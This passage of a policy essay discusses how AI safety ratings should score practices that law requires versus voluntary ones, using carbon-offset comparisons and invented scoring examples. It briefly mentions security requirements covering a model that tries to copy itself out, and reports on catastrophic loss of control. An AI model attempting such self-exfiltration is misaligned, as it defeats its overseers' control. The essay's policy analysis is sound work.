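But besides the legal test, the standard normally requires evidence that a project would not be financially viable without the credits and that its technology is not already common practice. Voluntary safety frameworks would struggle to pass similar tests. Anthropic published its first framework before the first AI Safety Index came out in December 2024, so the index cannot have caused it. Frameworks are also now common practice among the largest American developers. A rater who discounts Chinese compliance on grounds of additionality should also give these developers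 little credit for merely having a framework.

The rule can discourage legislation too. If a new law would end a project's credits, a government whose companies earn money from them has a reason not to pass it. The CDM Executive Board's *Clarifications on the Consideration of National and/or Sectoral Policies and Circumstances* dealt with this problem in an earlier UN scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism. The board wanted to take national policies into account without creating perverse incentives. According to a later UNFCCC text on the scheme, the solution was to let developers ignore policies favouring cleaner technology that the government had introduced since November 2001 when estimating what emissions would have been without the project.

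A safety rating involves no payment, so it would influence legislation much less than a payment would. Still, a company that expected to lose points whenever its home state legislated would have one more reason to oppose the law. Full credit for compliance could instead lead companies to do only what the law requires. Matten and Moon mention suggestions that some Indian companies are reluctant to consider human rights in their supply chains because they have already paid the country's compulsory CSR tax. The Future of Life Institute has a similar worry about Chinese developers and urges them to move beyond "passive deference to regulation".

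The comparison with carbon fails on its most important point, because companies cannot trade rating points. A company under California's emissions cap can use offset credits in place of some cuts to its own emissions. If a landfill sold credits for 1,000 tonnes of reductions that the law already required, the buyer could emit 1,000 tonnes more, and the benefit of the law would disappear. Firm A cannot sell its point to a competitor that wants to skip a test, so the worst result of crediting legal compliance is a misleading score. Safety practices also have no common unit like the tonne, so a rater cannot calculate exactly how far a company goes beyond the legal minimum.

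For the hospital, a safety rating is better compared to an air-quality monitor than to a carbon credit, because the monitor's readings include any improvement that clean-air laws produced.

#### Different risks and unpublished results

Obeying a law should earn nothing under an indicator for severe risks if the law concerns something else, as most Chinese duties do. But this isn't a reason to deny legal duties equal credit in general, because a voluntary framework that leaves out biological weapons should earn nothing for them either.

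Raters should also avoid applying this point to everything Chinese authorities do. Sacks agrees that the official review before launch mainly checks whether models meet China's content controls. But she rejects a claim she often hears from Western commentators, that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China cares only about protecting the Communist Party. She cites, among other evidence, a September 2026 report linked to the Cyberspace Administration that covers a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI and calls for evaluations before deployment. The report imposes no duty, so it should not earn any company credit today. If its recommendations became binding, they would cover the same risks as a Western safety framework.

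A rater should credit only what somebody can check, and the results of Chinese security assessments are kept confidential. But the confidentiality rule protects the company's own secrets and doesn't stop it from publishing its results, so a company can't blame the law for leaving them unpublished. Tencent's system card shows how much a Chinese company can publish if it wants to.

Outsiders cannot check much voluntary practice, just as they cannot check much legal compliance. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Equal treatment therefore means asking for the same evidence in both cases. A rater who accepts an American company's description of its internal procedures, but gives no weight to a Chinese company's description of its legally required tests, applies two standards.

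### Two hard cases

In the first case, a company has voluntarily published a safety framework. A statute then requires the company to have a framework and follow it, and the company leaves the text unchanged. SB 53 did roughly this to several Californian developers on 1 January 2026. Matten and Moon call the general process "implicitization", in which the rules for all businesses absorb what some companies had been doing by choice. One of their examples is social and environmental reporting, once a typical voluntary activity, which most European and North American governments now require.

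In the other case, a company lobbied for the law it now obeys. Anthropic, for example, has argued publicly for SB 53. Chinese developers have influenced their own rules by helping to draft the standards behind the security assessment.

| Argument | A framework becomes a duty overnight | A company lobbied for the law it obeys |
|---|---|---|
| The practice protects people whatever its cause | Same credit as the day before | Same credit as for a company that opposed the law |
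| Laws last longer than policies | Slightly more credit | More credit, unless the company could also get the law weakened |
| Companies should not lose points for their jurisdiction | No points lost when the state legislates | No extra points for lobbying where others had no chance to lobby |
| Compliance shows little about the company | The earlier choice still counts, but less as it ages | The lobbying may show something; compliance adds little |
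| Credit should reward choices | Nothing for keeping the text, something for improving it | Credit for the lobbying, not for compliance |
| The duty may cover other risks | No change, since the text is the same | Depends on which risks the law covers |
| Nobody can check unpublished compliance | No change if the evidence stays public | Lobbying in private is hard to check too |

#### The unchanged framework

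The company is as safe just after midnight as it was just before. If its score fell, the hospital would probably misread the change as a decline in safety. Suppose a competitor copies the framework the next morning because the law requires it to have one. If both companies follow the text equally well, the hospital should want them to have the same score.

The engineer should distinguish between the two companies, because only one wrote a framework before the law required it. That evidence still counts after the law takes effect, but it becomes dated. After several years under the law, nobody can tell from the framework's existence whether the company would keep one voluntarily.

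California's carbon offset rules cover almost the same situation. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Offset Projects Using ARB Compliance Offset Protocols*, if a new law starts to require the reductions a project is making, the project can keep earning credits until its current crediting period ends, but it cannot renew that period. A project not listed before the law took effect can earn credits only for reductions beyond what the law requires. The UNFCCC likewise requires projects that do their own legal analysis to repeat it at each renewal, if not sooner.

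A rating meant to encourage improvement could follow this example. The company that acted early would keep its credit for a fixed time, while the company that copied would earn incentive credit only for going further than the law. This would encourage companies to adopt good practices before the law requires them. But the case for a grace period is weaker here than in carbon markets, where a project developer may have bought expensive equipment expecting to sell credits. A framework costs much less to write, and nobody promised companies credit for writing one.

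The Californian regulation also withholds credits for reductions made while a project is breaking the environmental, health and safety laws that apply to it, but it gives no extra credits for obeying them. The invented figures above suggest a similar approach to judging character.

#### The company that wanted the law

When a company helped bring a rule about, it is harder to attribute its compliance to the state alone. It is less clear what the lobbying shows about the company's character. The company may have wanted all its competitors to be as careful as it was. It may also have backed a weak law to prevent a stricter one, or a law that required little change because it already complied. Matten and Moon note that companies influence regulation through lobbying, and they cite research that attributes some turning points in corporate responsibility to attempts to avert regulation. They acknowledge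 that their own analysis leaves out this kind of politics, so it does not help a rater tell these motives apart.

A rater can at least compare what the company asked for with what the final law required. If the company asked for outside audits and the legislature removed them, the company was willing to accept more than the law requires. If the company wanted the audits removed, its support for the final text should count for little. A company with enough influence to get a law passed may also have enough to get it weakened, so the law may be less durable than it looks.

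Applying the carbon rule strictly would give the company no credit for obeying the law and could overlook its most important contribution. Suppose the law covers ten developers, four of which had no framework before. By helping to pass the law, the company may have done more for public safety than it did with its own framework.

A company that lobbied for a safety law should get credit for the lobbying, but the Future of Life Institute already has a separate indicator for how companies engage with safety regulation. A rater who also raised the company's marks for compliance would count the lobbying twice. A competitor that opposed the law but obeyed it just as carefully should get equal marks for its safety practices and lower marks for its policy engagement.

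Both cases are awkward for a rating with a single grade. The hospital needs the grade to stay the same at midnight, the engineer wants it to reflect which company acted first, and the campaigner wants points to go to something the companies have not yet done. The Future of Life Institute's statement that Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation is a useful warning to the engineer. It should make no difference to the hospital, provided that the regulation covers the risks the hospital is worried about and the companies follow it.

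## How could one rubric score both?

A rater who publishes grades needs a rule for scoring practices that the law requires, even if no single grade suits the hospital, the engineer and the campaigner. Five rules cover most of the sensible options. Several of them treat the legally required part of a practice differently from the rest, so the rater first needs a way to separate the two.

### Five rules and an invented example

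Suppose a rater scores each practice from 0 (absent) to 4 (as good as anyone could reasonably expect). For practice $i$, let $s_i$ be the company's score and $L_i$ the score a company would earn by doing only what the law requires, which is 0 where no law applies. The legally required part of the score is $r_i = \min(s_i, L_i)$, and the part beyond the law is $v_i = s_i - r_i$. A company that scores 3 where the law requires 2 has $r_i = 2$ and $v_i = 1$.

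- Full credit ignores the law and adds up the scores: $\sum s_i$.
- Credit beyond the law counts only what the law does not require: $\sum v_i$.
- Half credit counts the legally required part at half its value: $\sum (v_i + \tfrac{1}{2} r_i)$.
- Risk weighting gives full credit but multiplies each score by a weight for the practice's bearing on severe risk: $\sum w_i s_i$.
- Two scores means publishing $\sum s_i$ and $\sum v_i$ side by side without combining them.

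The three companies below are invented. Where the law requires a practice, assume that it requires everything the company does.

| Practice | Weight | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Incident reporting | 2 | 2 | 3 (required) | 3 (required) |
| Labelling of AI output | 0.5 | 1 | 4 (required) | 2 |

| Rule | Company A | Company B | Company C |
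|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Credit beyond the law | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Half credit | 6 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Risk weighting | 13.5 | 8 | 13 |
| Two scores | 6 and 6 | 7 and 0 | 7 and 4 |

Company B ties for first under full credit, although it does no dangerous-capability testing. Risk weighting moves it to last place, even though it keeps full credit for obeying the law. For a rating of severe-risk management, B's weakness is that it doesn't test, and the rater can show this without deciding whether compliance deserves less credit than a voluntary practice.

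B's last place doesn't depend much on the exact weights. With the other two weights unchanged, B stays last as long as the weight for testing is above about 1.2. But A would lose its lead over C if the weight for incident reporting rose from 2 to just 2.5, which would tie them at 14.5. A rater who publishes weighted scores should therefore also publish the weights and say which rankings would change under other reasonable ones.

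Half credit has a similar problem, because there is no particular reason to choose one half. At any fraction above two thirds, C overtakes A, and above six sevenths B does too. The rater's choice of fraction can therefore decide who comes first, even though the rule looks like a compromise between full credit and none.

Credit beyond the law also fails to penalize a company for breaking the law. If B stopped reporting incidents and labelling its output, it would break the law, but its score would still be 0. The rater could fix this by adding up $s_i - L_i$ and letting the total go below zero, in which case B's score would fall to −7.

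The two-score rule avoids both problems because nobody has to choose a fraction and the first score falls when a company breaks the law. The hospital can use the first score, and the engineer can use the second. A rater can also weight both scores for risk, which gives A 13.5 and 13.5, B 8 and 0, and C 13 and 7.

#### What a score from 0 to 4 would mean

Each practice needs a written scale, or two raters will give different scores for the same evidence. For dangerous-capability testing, a published benchmark result might earn a 1, and structured internal tests for the main severe risks might earn a 2. Adding outside testers with enough access and time might earn a 3. The EU code recommends at least twenty business days for testing, according to METR (2026). A 4 might also require controlled trials of how much the model helps people do something dangerous, and an independent review of the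 company's own tests.

Probably no current developer would earn a 4 on this scale. The Future of Life Institute found that none had run such trials on the flagship models in its July 2026 index, and that almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review. Z.ai's published score for GLM-5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities would earn at most a 1, because Z.ai reported it as a measure of the model's ability and not as part of a risk assessment.

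### When nobody has seen the practice

The scores above assume that the rater knows what each company does. Often the rater knows only that a company has a duty or has made a promise. The simplest adjustment is to multiply the score by the probability $p$ that the company carries out the practice:

$$\text{expected score} = p \times s_i$$

If the rater has to infer both of B's practices from legal duties, and $p$ is 0.6, B's full-credit score of 7 becomes 4.2. If A publishes evidence for everything it does, it keeps its 6 and overtakes B. If the only evidence for A's practices is its own promises, its 6 becomes 3.6 and B stays ahead. The adjustment is fair only if the rater applies it to promises as well as duties.

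A probability of 0.6 is a reasonable starting point for a promise. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories (0.6) had published the framework they promised, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. Three companies are too few to justify a lower figure for Chinese developers in general. The 53% average for the White House pledges is close to 0.6. Neither figure shows the large differences between promises, so a rater should use a separate probability for each practice where there is enough evidence.

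There is no comparable figure for legal duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged it too early to assess in detail how the new European, Californian and South Korean requirements would affect companies' practices. Starting duties at 0.6 as well therefore reflects a lack of evidence. A rater who thinks penalties make compliance more likely could start higher, but should state that assumption and show how much it affects the ranking.

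#### Evidence that should raise the figure

Evidence should raise the probability to the extent that a company carrying out the practice is more likely to produce it than one that is not. If the first kind of company produces the evidence with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$, the new figure is

$$p' = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

In one invented case, an outside audit passes 95% of the companies that carry out a practice and 20% of those that don't, so a pass raises $p$ from 0.6 to about 0.88 and B's score from 4.2 to 6.1. In another, 98% of the first group and 80% of the second complete a filing, so completing it raises $p$ only to 0.65 and B's score to 4.5. The filing number is weak evidence that a company carries out the practice, because companies that don't can get one almost as easily.

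The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should therefore raise the figure considerably. As METR explains, the auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Test results for a named model and a regulator's published inspection would also raise the figure a lot, while a record of penalties against other companies would raise it a little. But an audit of procedure should not raise the score for the framework's quality.

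Sometimes the rater can check compliance directly. Anyone can generate a hundred images with B's product and look for the labels. If every image is labelled, B keeps its full 4 for labelling and the multiplier applies only to the 3 for incident reporting, for a total of 5.8. Incident reports are usually confidential, so B would have to persuade its regulator or an auditor to confirm that it files them.

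Evidence about compliance can't raise the score for a practice that the company doesn't have, so B scores 0 for dangerous-capability testing whatever the probability.

### Signing the Seoul or the Chinese commitments

All five rules give points for practices, so a company earns none directly for signing a text, but the rater can infer practices from what it signed. To compare companies that signed different texts, the rater can match the texts clause by clause, score each clause for how definite and checkable it is, and multiply that score by follow-through. Follow-through is 1 if the company has evidently done what it promised, 0 if it evidently hasn't, and $p$ if nobody outside can tell.

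This extends the yes-or-no scoring of Wang and colleagues. The table below gives each clause an illustrative mark on a scale from 0 (no such clause) to 4 (a checkable action with a deadline).

| Clause | Seoul text | Chinese text | Z.ai (signed both) | DeepSeek (signed the Chinese text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 4 | 0 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Set risk thresholds or baselines | 3 | 1 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
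| Make someone responsible for safety | 2 | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Secure data and infrastructure | 1 | 2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

A rubric that gave points for signing alone would give Z.ai 10 and DeepSeek 5. If the rubric also counts follow-through, most of that gap disappears. The remaining difference comes from Z.ai's safety team, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited. Both companies get 0 for the missing framework, so DeepSeek gains nothing from never having promised one.

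Z.ai signed both texts, so the rater has to avoid counting the same practice twice. One suitable method, which Stelling and colleagues use for some of their criteria, is to count only the highest-scoring route when a company can reach the same objective in several ways. Z.ai has not published the thresholds it promised at Seoul, so that route earns 0. It may still have set the vaguer baselines in the Chinese text, which would earn 0.6.

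The rater might also lower $p$ for Z.ai's other promises because it broke this one. With $p$ at 0.4, Z.ai's total would be 3.2. The reduction should probably be modest, because Z.ai has since done safety work that it hadn't promised.

A rule that credits only work beyond what the law requires would remove some of the points for data and infrastructure, because Chinese law already requires part of that work. An outside test for loss of control, like the one DeepSeek commissioned for V4 Pro, would keep full credit under every rule. The rater should record it as a separate practice rather than try to match it to a clause.

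### Signing the EU code

The Future of Life Institute says its indicator for the EU code shows "voluntary compliance" with obligations under the AI Act. The phrase is odd, since only the way of demonstrating compliance is voluntary. Under the five rules, signing the code would earn no credit by itself, but the rater would use the code to identify which practices to look for.

Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused to. Suppose testing as the code describes it is worth 3 points. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber testing for Mistral Large 3, so the rater can only infer it from the signature and the duty behind it, which gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Even that score assumes the model is powerful enough for the duty to apply. In a published report, Meta concluded that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold for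 chemical and biological weapons. If the rater gives Meta's testing only 2 points, Meta still scores higher, because its evidence is public and needs no multiplier.

Credit for going beyond the law is harder to apply, because the rater must decide whether the code's details are part of the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that the Act doesn't require third-party evaluation but the code does, with exceptions. Industry complained that this requirement went beyond the Act. On that view, a signatory that hires outside testers is doing more than the law requires.

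Under the Commission's guidelines, as METR quotes them, companies that don't follow the code are expected to explain how they comply, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the code's. If the regulator uses the code to judge companies that refused to sign it, a rater should probably treat the code's measures as the legal baseline for every company the law covers. Signing would then add nothing to a company's score. A published gap analysis would give raters a clause-by-clause comparison already checked by people with access to confidential evidence.

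### A framework published under SB 53

SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, which complicates any rule that treats legal duties differently from voluntary commitments. Suppose a developer's framework promises monthly security tests that the statute doesn't mention. One could argue that the tests are now a legal duty and should earn no credit for going beyond the law.

This would punish companies for making specific promises. A better baseline is the least the company could have written and still complied with the statute. The monthly tests then count as going beyond the law because the company chose to promise them, even though it must now keep the promise. The score for merely having a framework counts entirely as legal compliance.

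The baseline also depends on where else the company operates. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects its model weights but sets no minimum level of protection. METR notes that the EU code requires the security goal to cover at least non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. Suppose a bare description would earn a score of 1, while the code's minimum and the company's actual framework would each earn 3.

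| Rule | Company subject only to SB 53 | Company also subject to the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 3 | 3 |
| Credit beyond the law | 2 | 0 |
| Half credit | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The two companies have identical security, but the second loses points because it sells in Europe. Most large American developers sell there, so a rater who compared their frameworks only with Californian law would overstate how much of their work is voluntary. The same applies to a Chinese developer that offers a covered model in the EU. A company's baseline should be the strictest law that applies to the practice, wherever the company is based.

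### Existing maps of obligations

A rater could base the list of clauses on CSIS's comparison of nine texts, including six American state bills, the EU code and the Seoul commitments, by type of measure. All nine include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation, so these four would make good first rows. CSIS also found that the texts differ more in which models and risks they cover than in the measures they contain. A rater should therefore match the risk as well as the measure, to avoid pairing a test for large-scale manipulation with one for biological weapons. The comparison leaves out the Chinese rules and commitments.

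*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classifies provisions by whether they are binding, which raters must know to credit companies for going beyond the law. It found 85 binding provisions, more than half of them in the EU and Brazil, and none in ten of the twenty jurisdictions. France and Germany impose no reporting duty of their own, but EU law directly imposes one on companies there. A rater who looked up only French law would wrongly record Mistral's reporting as voluntary. The mapping covers only middle powers, so somebody would have to do the same work for China and the United States.

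The Future of Life Institute's map comes closest to what a rater needs, because it matches legal provisions to individual indicators. Stelling and colleagues suggest that future work could also match their 65 criteria to the EU code. On whether developers have kept their commitments, CSIS cites the Seoul Commitment Tracker, in which a group called Project Midas gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse.

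None of these projects covers how many points a legal duty should earn compared with a promise. They would save a rater much of the legal research, but the rater would still have to choose among the five rules.

### What each rule costs

| Rule | Data needed | Legal expertise | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | Evidence of each practice | Little | Improve cheap practices that do little for safety |
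| Credit beyond the law | Evidence of each practice and the legal minimum for it | A lot, updated with every new law | Present a required practice as voluntary |
| Half credit | The same | The same | The same, for half the gain |
| Risk weighting | Evidence of each practice and reasons for the weights | Little, but technical expertise instead | Present ordinary work as severe-risk work |
| Two scores | The same as for credit beyond the law | The same | Advertise whichever score is higher |

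Full credit is the easiest rule to apply, but also the easiest to exploit. Company A could raise its labelling score from 1 to 4 and its total from 6 points to 9, passing both competitors without reducing any severe risk. With risk weighting, the same improvement would earn 1.5 points, half as much as improving its dangerous-capability testing by one step.

The main burden of any rule that separates legal duties from voluntary choices is the legal expertise it requires. New York and California have nearly identical laws, yet *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) still identifies differences that could matter to companies trying to comply with both. Relying on draft bills can also lead to errors. According to CSIS, California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement before the final text. A rater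 working from the July version would have denied companies credit for voluntary audits.

The rater also needs to know which models exceed the computing-power thresholds in the laws, but companies often don't publish how much computing power they used. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models were above California's threshold and about fifteen were between the European threshold and California's higher one. For those fifteen, an error in the estimate could lead the rater to count a voluntary practice as a legal duty, or the reverse.

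Clause matching takes less work per company once the list exists, but companies can respond by changing their promises. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. If a rating measured only the share of promises kept, a company could improve its score by deleting a clause it was about to break. Multiplying the strength of each clause by follow-through removes that reward, because deleted and broken clauses both earn 0.

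Companies can also pressure the rater over the probability multiplier, for example by arguing that their own figure should be 0.9. The rater can reply that publishing the evidence would make the multiplier unnecessary. Publishing is harder for a company whose proof is in a confidential filing, but it could still ask the regulator or an independent auditor to confirm the practice without releasing the details.
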